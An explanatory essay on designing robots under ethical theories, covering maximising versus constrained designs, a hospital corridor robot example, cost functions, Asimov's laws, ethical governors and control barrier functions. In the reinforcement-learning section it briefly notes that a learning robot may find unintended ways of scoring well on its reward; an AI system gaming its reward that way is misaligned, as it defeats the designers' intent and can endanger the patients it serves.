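# Designing robots to act under ethical theories

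## What does it mean for a robot to act under an ethical theory?

Machine ethics is the study of how machines ought to behave toward people and how engineers can build machines that behave that way. It covers robots that carry, drive, nurse or fight, as well as software without a body. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey by ethicists and computer scientists, reports two main reasons people give for working in the field. One is fear of what autonomous machines will do without any ethics. The other is that writing a moral theory in a form a computer can run is a good way to find out what the theory requires.

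Ethical theories differ on what makes an action right, so they suggest different robot designs. Utilitarianism suggests a maximising robot, which picks the action with the highest expected value. Theories of duty suggest a constrained robot, which first rules out forbidden actions and then chooses among the rest. Some designs mix the two.

### How a robot chooses

A mobile robot repeats a loop. It reads its sensors and uses the noisy, incomplete readings to estimate the state of the world, including where it is, where the people are, and which way they are moving. It then predicts the outcome of each of several actions and selects one.

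*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes a small humanoid robot that illustrates the loop. Its builders, Vanderelst and Winfield, started from a standard controller with three layers. The top layer generates goals ("deliver package"), the middle one turns goals into tasks ("pick up object"), and the bottom one turns tasks into movements ("move arm up"). They then added a "consequence engine", which contains a model of the world and of the robot itself. Every few seconds, it predicts the result of the current plan. If that result is bad enough, it interrupts the plan and sets new goals.

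A simpler case for comparing designs is a hospital robot that meets a patient in a corridor while carrying medicine. It can wait, take a detour, or squeeze past. Waiting or taking a detour carries no risk of a fall, but the delay does some harm to the person who needs the medicine. Squeezing past is quicker but might knock the patient over. The designers count a fall as 1,000 units of harm, and the robot estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one if it squeezes past.

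| Action | Harm through delay | Expected harm from a fall | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Detour | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Squeeze past | 1 | 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 | 2 |

The maximising robot squeezes past, because 2 is the lowest number in the last column. A constrained robot might have rules that forbid any action with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of knocking someone over. Squeezing past carries ten times that risk, so this robot rejects it without considering its number in the last column. It then waits, because waiting has the lower number of the two remaining actions.

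Neither robot has malfunctioned. Both had the same sensor readings, risk estimate and figures for harm. Over a thousand such meetings, squeezing past would save 2,000 units of delay compared with waiting, but would knock over one patient on average, a harm of 1,000 units. Someone could think this an excellent trade-off, or think that no hospital should let its machines make it.

### Where the theory enters

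The most obvious place to put an ethical theory in a robot is its goal. If a robot minimises a cost function (the formula that gives each plan a number), somebody has to decide what goes into the formula, and assigning 1,000 to a fall is a moral judgement. Vanderelst and Winfield also put their robot's ethics in the goal, which is a little surprising because they programmed Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which read like prohibitions: do not harm humans, obey them, and protect yourself, in that order of priority. Nallur explains that the robot implements them as large negative scores for any predicted state that breaks a law, with the largest penalty for the First Law.

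Ethics can also serve as a limit on a robot's actions. A runtime filter, which some authors call an ethical governor, checks each proposed action and blocks or alters any that breaks the rules. Nallur distinguishes rules, which typically state what a machine may do in a given context, from constraints, which state what must not happen. The corridor robot's limit of 1 in 10,000 is a constraint in this sense, and it does not specify how the robot keeps the patient upright.

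A machine can instead learn its ethics from training data. Tolmeijer and colleagues, following an older scheme by Allen, Smit and Wallach, call this a bottom-up approach, in contrast to the top-down approach of translating a theory into code. An early medical program, which Nallur also covers, worked out general rules from training cases, and its designers hoped that trained biomedical ethicists would accept the results. If a patient refused an antibiotic that might save their life, the program would advise the nurse to try again to change the patient's mind. It only gave advice, and its designers never tested it with real users. As with other learning systems, the machine may learn the wrong rule, or learn the right one and fail to extend it to cases unlike those in the data. Designers also still have choices to make. In reinforcement learning, where a machine adjusts its behaviour in response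 to rewards, somebody has to decide what earns a reward.

Finally, designers may use ethical reasoning to design a robot without building that reasoning into it. Suppose the hospital's engineers debate how to protect frail patients, and then cap the robot's speed at a slow walk and fit a soft bumper. The robot has no representation of the ethical reasons for these features.

### The theories in outline

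Act utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. In the classic version, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, one adds up the good an act does for everyone, subtracts the bad, and compares the result with that of every other act open to the agent. Everyone's well-being counts equally, so the patient in the corridor gets no more weight than the patient upstairs waiting for the medicine.

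Utilitarians disagree about whether an act's rightness depends on its actual or expected consequences. The encyclopedia's example is Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus crashes and the teenager dies. If an act's rightness depends on its actual consequences, Alice acted wrongly, though nobody should blame her. Many people find that absurd and turn to expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* (Hooker, 2020) gives the example of an act with a 40% chance of an outcome worth +5 and a 60% chance of one worth −3, which has an expected value of 2 − 1.8, or 0.2. The dispute has little practical importance for an engineer, since a robot has only its estimates to go on when it chooses.

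Under rule utilitarianism, the right act follows the rules whose general adoption would produce the most well-being, even when breaking them would do a bit more good. In the corridor, a rule utilitarian would ask what would happen if every hospital robot squeezed past patients, including how patients would feel about walking the corridors at all. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that nearly all the machines built on consequences so far use the act version. They also point out that a rule-utilitarian machine might run exactly the same rules as one built on duties. The two would differ in why their designers chose the rules, which an observer could not tell from watching the robot.

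Deontological theories, the theories of duty, hold that some choices are wrong no matter how good their effects are. The standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) is a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing one healthy patient for his organs. If the killing has no other important effects, act utilitarianism seems to require it, but deontologists say the surgeon may not do it.

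Deontologists also defend side constraints, which are moral limits on what an agent itself may do, even where breaking them would prevent more breaches by others. Suppose a robot could stop two other robots from each knocking a patient over, but only by knocking over a third patient itself. Doing so would mean fewer falls, but a side constraint against knocking people over forbids it. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, note that some deontologists would allow an agent to override a constraint, especially when nothing else will avert a catastrophe.

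Deontologists often care about intentions as well as conduct. In an example from Tolmeijer and colleagues, John means to deceive Sally about the shortest way to work, but he is badly informed and tells her the truth by accident. A Kantian will still say that he acted wrongly. It is hard to see what would correspond to such an intention in a delivery robot, so a robot built on duties will normally reproduce only the part of the theory about behaviour.

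Virtue ethics starts from character. *Virtue Ethics* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a virtue as a deep-seated disposition to notice, feel, choose and act in certain ways. Exercising a virtue well takes practical wisdom, the understanding that lets a person see what matters in a situation. A shopkeeper who deals fairly only to avoid being caught cheating lacks the virtue of honesty, even though his actions are honest. So it would be rash to infer a virtue from a few good actions. A robot that never touches a patient, for example, has not shown that it is considerate.

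Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* concludes that engineers can build a robot with consequentialist ethics, but that a deontological or virtuous robot is much harder even to think about. This seems right for virtue ethics but too pessimistic for deontology, because a runtime filter can make a machine obey a prohibition fairly directly if someone can write the prohibition down.

### Standards of rightness and decision procedures

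A utilitarian need not build the maximising robot, because a moral theory can serve as a standard of rightness or as a decision procedure. A standard of rightness gives the conditions that make an act right, while a decision procedure is the method an agent uses to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses golf as an analogy. The laws of physics govern the flight of the ball, but a golfer would not play better by trying to calculate the forces before every shot. Jeremy Bentham, a founder of utilitarianism, did not expect people to run his calculation of pleasures and pains before every moral judgement.

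Hooker explains why people should mostly not choose by calculating expected values. They often don't know all their options, the possible results, or how good or likely those results would be. Finding out can take more time and effort than it is worth. Hooker imagines walking to work for months while he researches which of two cheap bicycles to buy. People also miscalculate, especially in a hurry and in their own favour. And if everyone knew that everyone else would lie or steal whenever doing so seemed to have the highest expected value, nobody could trust anybody. Nearly all consequentialists therefore recommend ordinary rules against violence, theft, lying and promise-breaking. Hooker adds a rule for preventing disasters, which can override the others.

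Even a good decision procedure will sometimes pick an act that is wrong by the utilitarian's own standard. Hooker accepts this, and compares two procedures that each lead to 1,000 acts. The first gets 990 exactly right and 10 disastrously wrong. The second never finds the best act, but each of its choices is only slightly worse than the best, so it may well do more good in total.

So a convinced act utilitarian could build the robot that waits in the corridor. She might distrust the estimate of 1 in 1,000, or think that patients need to know the machine will keep its distance. It is less clear how much of Hooker's case carries over from people to robots. The problem of ignorance applies fully to robots. Calculation is easier for a computer, although Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that working out utilities can still take so much computing that the machine has to approximate. A delivery robot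 has no interests of its own to favour, but its cost function might favour its owner's, for instance if the hospital tracks late deliveries more carefully than bruises.

### Following a theory without being a moral agent

The robot with the soft bumper and the robot that adds up expected harms are ethical in different senses. The usual terms for these senses come from the philosopher James Moor, whose *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) begins with ethical impact agents. Their actions have good or bad effects on people, whether or not anyone intended them. Even a digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. Moor's examples include a cash machine that must pay out the right amount and a cockpit alarm that warns of nearby ground. Explicit ethical agents process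 ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Full ethical agents can do this and also have consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about something) and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard example.

The slow robot with its bumper is an implicit ethical agent. The two robots that compute the risk of a fall are harder to classify. Tolmeijer and colleagues count a machine as explicit if its programming or reasoning contains moral premises, and a penalty for falls or a ban on risking them seems to be such a premise. But by Moor's fuller description, a machine that makes one calculation about one kind of corridor hardly qualifies. Moor conceded in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) that the line between implicit and explicit may sometimes be only a matter of degree. Tolmeijer and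 colleagues also object that Moor never defines an agent, so it is debatable whether an autopilot is one.

The survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues cites a stricter definition from the philosopher Kenneth Himma, for whom a moral agent must be able to choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules correctly in the standard cases. Himma thinks this requires consciousness, which Tolmeijer and colleagues saw no sign of in the systems of their day.

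None of that stops a robot from following a theory's verdicts. Moor compares such a robot to a chess program, which makes good moves without being aware that it is playing. Torrance, in *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics?* (2009), proposes the word "paraethics" for the standards of behaviour that people should hold robots to, even if robots can never have real moral responsibilities. The corridor robot only needs to meet standards of this kind. It can wait for the patient, as a considerate porter would, without caring about the patient. If it knocks someone over, there is no point in punishing it. Moor advises repairing or reprogramming the machine in such cases.

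## How is a robot built to maximise expected value?

A maximising robot chooses by a rule that fits on one line. For each action *a* open to it, the robot computes

EV(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × V(*o*)

Here *o* is a possible outcome, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome if the robot takes action *a*, V(*o*) is the outcome's value, and Σ means that the robot adds up the products of probability and value over all outcomes. The robot then takes the action with the highest total. If the designers score outcomes by harm instead of value, it takes the action with the lowest total, which is equivalent.

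The hospital robot assigns 1 unit of harm to squeezing past the patient if she stays upright (probability 0.999) and 1,001 units if she falls (probability 0.001). It multiplies each harm by its probability and adds the results, which gives an expected harm of 2 units.

A designer who cares only about consequences could still reject this rule. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) compares it with a more cautious rule, which picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Waiting would cause at most 3 units of harm and squeezing past could cause 1,001, so a robot following the cautious rule would wait. The two rules take about equally long to compute. But the cautious rule ignores probabilities, so the robot would wait even if the chance of a fall were one in a billion.

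### The same rule in a controller

A moving robot has to choose a path and a speed many times a second, and its options don't come as a list of three. Engineers often handle this with optimal control, a method first developed for steering rockets. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, explain it with a car that has to follow a desired path. The controller predicts where a series of steering commands would take the car at several moments over a time horizon, gives the result a cost, and looks for the commands with the lowest cost. Their cost function is

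J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

The first sum adds up the squares of e(i), the car's distance from the desired path at each moment. The second adds up the changes in the steering angle, δ, from one moment to the next. The engineers choose the weights, C₁ and C₂.

Suppose one plan strays from the path by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 metres and changes the steering by 2 degrees in all. A second plan strays by 0.1, 0.1 and 0 metres but needs 10 degrees of steering. With C₁ at 100 and C₂ at 1, the gentle plan totals 14 + 2 = 16 and the sharp one 2 + 10 = 12. The car chooses the lower total, so it steers sharply. If the engineers raise C₂ to 2, the totals become 18 and 22, and the car steers gently.

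Engineers can bring ethics into this formula by adding a term for predicted injuries. Gerdes and Thornton think such a controller would work like an act consequentialist, since it looks for the best result separately in each situation. As written, the formula scores a single predicted path and contains no probabilities. To calculate expected cost, the controller has to score several possible futures for each plan and weight each score by how likely that future is.

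### What the engineers must supply

In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, Gips (1991) listed four things a consequentialist robot could use: ways to describe the current situation, generate possible actions, predict what each action would lead to, and judge how good the resulting situation is. He thought prediction was extremely difficult, but he saw judging the resulting situation as the ethical part.

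To make these judgements, the robot needs a measure of value. Bentham's was pleasure minus pain. Gips worries that nobody knows how to predict people's pleasure or well-being in numbers that can be added together or even compared. The corridor robot's designers avoided this problem by assigning the values themselves, counting a fall as 333 times as bad as a wait.

An essay on machine ethics on the website Reducing Suffering proposes preferences as the measure instead. It argues that one cannot define pleasure for every kind of agent without referring to what the agent prefers, and that preferences also protect against nasty surprises. A machine built to satisfy preferences would avoid results that nobody wants, which critics of a value system often say a machine would produce by applying it rigidly. The essay concedes that somebody still has to define a creature's preferences. This is the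 main difficulty for a delivery robot, because its sensors can detect that a patient is moving left at half a metre a second but reveal much less about whether she minds robots.

The engineers must also decide who counts, and how much. Gips writes the total as Σ wᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is the good or harm to person *i* and wᵢ is that person's weight. A utilitarian gives everyone the same weight. An egoist gives himself 1 and everyone else 0, and an altruist does roughly the opposite. One can answer the complaint that utilitarianism is unjust by giving more weight to people who are worse off. This changes the robot's decision in the corridor. With equal weights, the harm from squeezing past is 1 for the patient upstairs and 1 for the patient in the corridor. If the designers triple the weight of the patient in the corridor because she is frail, the total rises to 1 + 3 = 4, and the robot waits.

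The weights in a commercial robot may favour whoever buys it. Gerdes and Thornton point out that a car minimising total damage might injure its own occupant to spare others, which buyers are unlikely to want. But a car that mainly protects its occupant might put little weight on avoiding pedestrians, because hitting a pedestrian usually injures the occupant less than hitting another vehicle.

The engineers must also decide who counts. Gips asks about people in terminal comas, whales and robots, among others. The Reducing Suffering essay argues against any sharp cut-off, because two very similar creatures could fall on opposite sides of it and be treated completely differently. It prefers a continuous scale of moral standing. That seems reasonable, but the engineers would then have to find more numbers, including one for a blind visitor's guide dog.

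The robot's predictive model is limited by the information it has. To use a cost function based on injuries, a vehicle must identify the objects around it and estimate how badly a collision would hurt them. Gerdes and Thornton suggest that statistics from past crashes might help with the estimate. But in 2016 software could not classify objects with complete accuracy, and it might miss a person's posture or the direction they were facing. Gerdes and Thornton therefore doubt the value of highly detailed injury probabilities for objects that the car may have misidentified.

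The last choice is the time horizon. Ten seconds is long enough for the corridor robot to predict a fall, but too short to include the patient upstairs getting worse for lack of medicine, unless the designers assign a negative value to delay in advance, as they did here. It also leaves out the fear of walking in the corridor that some patients develop. A longer horizon includes more of what a utilitarian cares about, but makes the predictions less accurate.

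### Jeremy and the Utilibot

An early program avoided most of these problems by relying on a person's estimates. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes the program, Jeremy, which implements hedonistic act utilitarianism, the version that equates well-being with pleasure. The user enters an action and the name of someone it affects, then estimates how pleasant or unpleasant the effect would be and how likely it is. Jeremy converts the first estimate into a number from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable) and the second into 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It multiplies the two, adds up the products for everyone affected, and recommends the action with the highest total.

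Suppose a nurse asks Jeremy about the corridor. If the robot squeezes past, the patient upstairs is very likely to be somewhat pleased (1 × 0.8), and the patient in the corridor has a small chance of something very unpleasant (−2 × 0.2), for a total of 0.4. If the robot waits, the patient upstairs is somewhat likely to be somewhat displeased (−1 × 0.5), for a total of −0.5. Jeremy recommends squeezing past because it has the higher total.

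The recommendation matches the maximising robot's choice, but partly by luck, because Jeremy makes two errors in opposite directions. Its lowest probability is 0.2, so it exaggerates the danger of squeezing past by treating a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fall as 1 in 5. Its worst harm is −2, so it also understates the danger by counting a broken hip the same as two mild annoyances.

In the Andersons' full formula, each person's net pleasure is intensity × duration × probability. The input screen that Anderson and colleagues describe has no field for duration, and this omission can reverse a verdict. For example, a treatment might be very likely to bring one day of great relief (2 × 0.8 = 1.6) and somewhat likely to bring ten days of mild nausea (−1 × 0.5 = −0.5 a day). It scores 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1 without duration and 1.6 − 5 = −3.4 with it.

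Anderson and colleagues claim that an ideal version of such a program could follow the theory at least as well as a person with the same data, because it would calculate strictly, favour nobody and consider every possible action. The first two advantages are real, but the third is harder to accept, since Jeremy considers only the actions that somebody types in.

In *The Utilibot Project* (2005), Cloos proposed a more ambitious system, a mobile home robot that would choose its own actions to maximise human well-being. The design is built around two dynamic Bayesian networks, which model people and their surroundings. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows between those that directly affect each other, and each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. In a dynamic network, the variables repeat at successive moments, so the robot can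 use what it has just observed to estimate what will happen next. Jeremy's user supplied the probabilities, but a robot of this kind has to work them out itself.

The Andersons gave up maximising pleasure, mainly because it can permit violating one person's rights to benefit others. *Robot Be Good*, their article in Scientific American, describes a small humanoid robot, Nao, that weighs several duties against each other when reminding patients to take their medicine. The robot still needs much the same information as a maximiser. An overseer, typically a doctor, has to enter the greatest harm that missing the medicine could cause, how long that harm would take to occur, the greatest benefit of taking it, and how long before the patient would lose that benefit. An overseer can do this for one drug and one patient, but not for every person a robot passes in a corridor.

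### Learning what to do

A robot can learn some of this by experience. In reinforcement learning, engineers describe the task as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each such step. The robot looks for a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state, with the highest expected value of

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀ is the reward now, R₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future matters. At 0 only the immediate reward counts. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value.

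If the robot learns, engineers can avoid writing down the transition probabilities or the policy. They still have to choose the reward, and the robot may find unintended ways of scoring well. Stenseke notes that the method has done best in games such as Go, which have simple states and clear scores. Learning by trial and error is also more dangerous when an error can make a patient fall. A developer can train the robot in a simulator first, but then the accuracy of its estimates depends on whether simulated patients fall as real ones do.

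### How long the calculation takes

Suppose the engineers have supplied all of this, and the robot can look up the value of any action instantly. It can then easily pick the best of *n* actions by checking each one and remembering the best so far, which takes *n* checks. If it has to look up several values for each action, such as pleasure, fairness and trust, the work grows only in proportion to the number of values, provided it can just add them up.

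Maximising expected value is harder when the robot can do several things, because the value of a combination of actions may differ from the sum of their separate values. Suppose the corridor robot can sound a chime, slow down, move to the wall and pass the patient. Passing may be dangerous alone but quite safe if the robot also slows down. Four actions give 2⁴ − 1 = 15 combinations. The order may matter too, since a chime warns the patient if it sounds before the robot passes but startles her if it sounds during the pass. If each order is counted separately, the robot has 64 plans to evaluate.

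| Available actions | Choose one | Choose any combination | Choose any combination, in any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 billion billion |

These figures assume that the robot takes each action at most once. Stenseke shows that if any combination may be the best one, the robot must check them all to be sure of finding it. At a billion evaluations a second, checking every combination of 50 actions would still take 13 days, and 60 actions would take about 37 years, without counting different orders. (Stenseke gives 37 billion years for 60 actions, apparently by mistake.) Limiting plans to two actions reduces the work to at most *n*² evaluations, or 16 for the corridor robot.

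Real robots also have to work out the probabilities. Stenseke's example is a Bayesian network for a runaway trolley, with eight yes-or-no variables that include whether it is a public holiday, whether the operators are stressed and whether someone pulls the lever. Finding the exact probability of an event in an arbitrary Bayesian network is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Almost all computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve all such problems quickly, so in the worst case the calculation would become impractically slow as the network grows.

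The world also changes while the robot is deciding, and the robot sees only part of it. Stenseke compares one version of this problem to running a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where any unwatched child may be getting into mischief. Finding the best way to divide the babysitters' attention is intractable in general, and so is finding a way that is provably close to the best. No algorithm can find the optimal policy in every case for a robot that has to plan over an unlimited future with partial information.

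Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, but nobody needs a perfect one. These results concern the worst case, and a corridor robot with four actions can check all 64 plans instantly. A robot with too many plans to check can limit itself to looking a few seconds ahead, consider only a few promising plans, and estimate probabilities by running random simulations. People have to simplify too, and as Hooker argued, a utilitarian need not tell anyone to decide by calculating. The Reducing Suffering essay defends consequentialism for machines but accepts that computing every consequence would be impractical even for a superintelligent robot. It expects any sufficiently intelligent robot to adopt simpler rules.

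Engineers can build useful maximising robots by using approximation, but they give up the guarantee that the robot's choice is the best one, or even near it. Stenseke imagines a dilemma in which the best solution is worth 100 and the best approximation only 50. Approximating probabilities in an arbitrary Bayesian network is also NP-hard, so approximation doesn't remove the computational difficulty unless the problem has some helpful structure.

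Exact calculation is fast if the variables in a network form a simple chain, in which each affects only the next. But engineers who simplify a network to get such a chain may remove a cause that matters. If they leave out whether the floor is wet, for example, the robot's estimate of the chance of a fall can be badly wrong even though its calculation is exact. There is also a fast method of approximation for networks without probabilities close to 0, but it may not suit a robot that has to consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fall.

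### Goodall's motorcyclists

Even an accurate calculation can have bad effects if its scope is too narrow. Gerdes and Thornton retell a case from Noah Goodall, who has written on the ethics of automated vehicles. A car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. It hits the rider with the helmet because he is more likely to survive.

Suppose a car must hit one of two riders, only one of whom wears a helmet, and that a crash kills 30% of riders with helmets and 50% of riders without. Hitting the rider with the helmet lowers the expected number of deaths from 0.5 to 0.3. If those are the only consequences, an act utilitarian should approve of that choice.

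Suppose every car does this and picks at random when the two riders are dressed alike. The table gives a rider's chance of dying in such a crash.

| | The other rider wears a helmet | The other rider has no helmet |
|---|---|---|
| This rider wears a helmet | 15% | 30% |
| This rider has no helmet | 0% | 25% |

A rider is safer without a helmet, whatever the other rider does. If both riders therefore leave their helmets at home, a crash kills someone 50% of the time, compared with 30% if both had worn them. The car's calculation treats helmet use as fixed, but people decide whether to wear a helmet partly based on what cars do.

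The figures are invented, and the incentive might be weak in practice. Crashes in which a car must choose between two motorcyclists are surely rare, and a helmet protects its wearer in every other crash. But the same reasoning applies to any precaution that a car can detect. Gerdes and Thornton extend it to cars that aim for whichever vehicle best protects its occupants, which would take away the benefit of paying for a safer vehicle.

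A utilitarian can correctly reply that the car left out some consequences. A designer could have the car, or the company that programs it, compare general policies instead of single swerves, much as a rule utilitarian would. The model would then have to predict how thousands of riders will respond over several years, which is much harder than predicting a collision. Leaving helmets out of the calculation would be simpler. The car would then sometimes hit the rider who was more likely to die, but no rider could make himself safer by taking his helmet off.

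## How is a robot built to observe fixed constraints?

A constrained robot can have the same cost function as a maximising robot, but it only compares plans that break none of its rules. Engineers write its problem as

minimise J(*u*) subject to gᵢ(*x*, *u*) ≤ 0 for every rule *i*

Here *u* is a plan, such as a series of steering commands, and *x* is the situation. J is the cost of the plan, and gᵢ is positive if the plan would break rule *i*. Each of these conditions is a hard constraint, which means every plan must meet it, however much that raises J.

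After the engineers raised the weight on steering, the car's gentle plan cost 18 and its sharp plan cost 22. Suppose the desired path passes a cyclist at 1.2 metres. The gentle plan strays up to 0.3 metres towards her, leaving a gap of 0.9 metres, and the sharp plan strays up to 0.1 metres, leaving 1.1. If a rule requires a gap of at least 1 metre, then g is 1 minus the gap, which is 0.1 for the gentle plan and −0.1 for the sharp one. Only the sharp plan obeys the rule, so the car steers sharply even though this costs more. It would still do so if the engineers multiplied the weight on steering by a thousand.

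Gerdes and Thornton compare minimising a cost function to consequentialism and obeying constraints to deontology. They prefer to rule out collisions with a constraint rather than assign them a very high cost, because no gain in comfort or smoothness should ever count in favour of hitting someone. Mathematically, a ban on hitting pedestrians has the same form as a limit on engine power. The car is physically able to hit a pedestrian, but its controller rules out that plan just as it rules out one that needs twice the engine's horsepower.

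The constraint matches deontology quite closely in one respect, because it limits only the car's own motion and so works as a side constraint.

Some rules work better as costs than as constraints. Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car on a two-lane road with an obstacle blocking its lane. When they made both lane boundaries hard constraints, the car stopped behind the obstacle and blocked the traffic behind it. When they instead gave crossing the line a modest cost and kept the ban on collisions, the car went round the obstacle if nothing was coming. Human drivers also weigh traffic laws against saving time, as when they roll through stop signs or drive a little over the limit. Gerdes and Thornton therefore suggest constraints for collisions and costs for traffic laws, which combines the two designs.

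### From harm to collision

The most famous constraints for robots are Asimov's Three Laws, and engineers have found them a poor specification. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar et al., 2025) reports that roboticists in 2009 dismissed the laws because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Asimov himself wrote stories about how the laws go wrong. In one, a robot ordered to fetch fuel from a dangerous place runs in circles because its duty to obey and its duty to protect itself balance out.

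The wording of Asimov's First Law makes it hard to follow even without a conflict. The law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. To obey it, a robot must predict injuries just as a robot that minimises harm does. Gerdes and Thornton mention the film *I, Robot*, in which a robot calculates two people's chances of survival to several significant figures before deciding whom to save. They thought that ability would be much harder to build than the automated car.

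So they replaced "harm" with "collision", and ranked three rules:

1. The car should not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It should not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding this would break the first rule.
3. It should not collide with any other object, unless avoiding this would break either of the first two.

A car can follow these rules if it can detect objects and sort them into three categories. Sensors and software could already do this in 2016, with some mistakes. The car doesn't have to estimate anyone's injuries. A robot can use a rule only if its sensors can detect when it is breaking the rule or is about to.

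The simpler rules sometimes give worse results. A car that follows them will wreck an expensive vehicle to avoid bruising a pedestrian, though the bruise might harm society less. It might also swerve to avoid a collision and leave two other cars unable to avoid one. Gerdes and Thornton accept the first kind of result because collisions should be rare and people may value a car that clearly puts human life first. For the second, they suggest adding constraints and having vehicles communicate with each other.

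The hospital's engineers can't give the corridor robot a usable rule against frightening patients, but they can forbid it to come within half a metre of anyone. That rule would stop it from handing a patient a cup of water, and would still let it block her way to the toilet from 60 centimetres away.

### Runtime filters

Engineers can put the rules in a runtime filter between the controller and the motors, rather than in the controller itself. If a proposed action fails the filter's check, the filter alters it or triggers a fallback action, such as stopping.

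In 2008, Ronald Arkin presented one of the first detailed designs, for robots that carry weapons. As Nallur describes it, an ethical governor would allow only actions that comply with the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Arkin also proposed components that would constrain the robot's behaviour while it was still forming a plan, or turn an unethical action into an ethical one. Such constraints are attractive partly because the robot can report which of them stopped it. But the laws of war also require that harm to civilians be proportionate to the military objective, and Nallur knew of no governor that could assess this. An earlier governor, which used formal logic, had difficulty handling even simple contradictions between its rules.

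A more recent governor learns its check from examples. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, designed it for a robot arm. The governor reads a written description of the task and passes it to DistilBERT, a small language model that they had trained on descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable conduct. The model returns a probability *p* that the task is unsafe, and the governor computes a risk score:

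R = 0.6*p* + 0.2U + 0.2V

U measures the model's uncertainty and equals 1 minus the larger of the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". V is the variance of those two probabilities. If *p* is 0.9, then U is 0.1, V is 0.16, and R is 0.54 + 0.02 + 0.032 = 0.592. If R reaches a threshold, the arm abandons the task and moves to a safe pose.

With only two categories, R always rises when *p* rises, so a threshold on R has the same effect as a threshold on *p* alone. The formula's other terms only change where the threshold falls.

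In a test on 2,782 labelled descriptions, the model classified about 73% correctly. It raised false alarms on 324 of the 1,497 acceptable descriptions and passed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable ones, about a third. That is the wrong balance for a governor its designers call conservative, since a conservative filter should accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangers. During training, the model's error fell steadily on the examples it was learning from but rose on the others, a sign of memorisation. The robot tasks were also text descriptions, and the governor has no information about the scene beyond the text, so it would classify "Hand the cup to the patient" the same way whether the coffee was lukewarm or scalding.

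Other filters measure distances. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes one for a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that a person operates through virtual reality. The robot has to touch one electrical switch and keep away from an identical switch next to it, and it stands in a slightly different place on each visit. The filter adapts its constraints to the switch the operator has selected and continuously corrects the operator's commands. If the robot's hand moves towards the wrong switch, the filter stops it, and the operator can't restart the motion by holding the same command.

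### Control barrier functions

A filter that checks only whether the robot is breaking a rule now will often act too late, because robots can't stop instantly. A control barrier function makes the filter act earlier. Engineers choose a function h that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative in the forbidden region. In *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on two-armed robots, h is the shortest distance between an obstacle and the robot or anything it is holding. The calculation represents the robot as spheres and the obstacle as a box, so h can be negative even when they aren't touching.

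The filter then accepts only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which the margin h would change under the command, and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The inequality allows the margin to shrink quickly when h is large, only slowly when h is small, and not at all when h reaches zero. So if the robot starts with h at zero or above and its commands always satisfy the inequality, h never becomes negative.

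Suppose the corridor robot must stay at least half a metre from the patient. Then h is its distance from her in metres minus 0.5. With α set to 1 per second, the table shows the robot's highest permitted approach speed.

| Distance | Margin h | Patient stands still | Patient walks towards the robot at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 2.0 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s | 0 (stop) |
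| 0.7 m | 0.2 m | 0.2 m/s | −0.3 m/s (back away) |

If the controller commands 1.2 metres a second when the robot is one metre from a stationary patient, the filter lowers the speed to 0.5, the nearest value that satisfies the inequality. The filter places no other limits on the controller, which might be a maximising robot's controller, a neural network or a person with a joystick.

This guarantee is stronger than a classifier can give, but it holds only if the model is accurate. The table assumes the robot can change speed at once. A robot with a heavy load needs time to brake, and unless the engineers include braking in the model, it will come closer than half a metre to the patient. The guarantee also requires at least one command that satisfies the inequality. If the patient keeps walking towards the robot and a wall stops it from backing away, the situation is infeasible, meaning no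 available action meets all the hard constraints.

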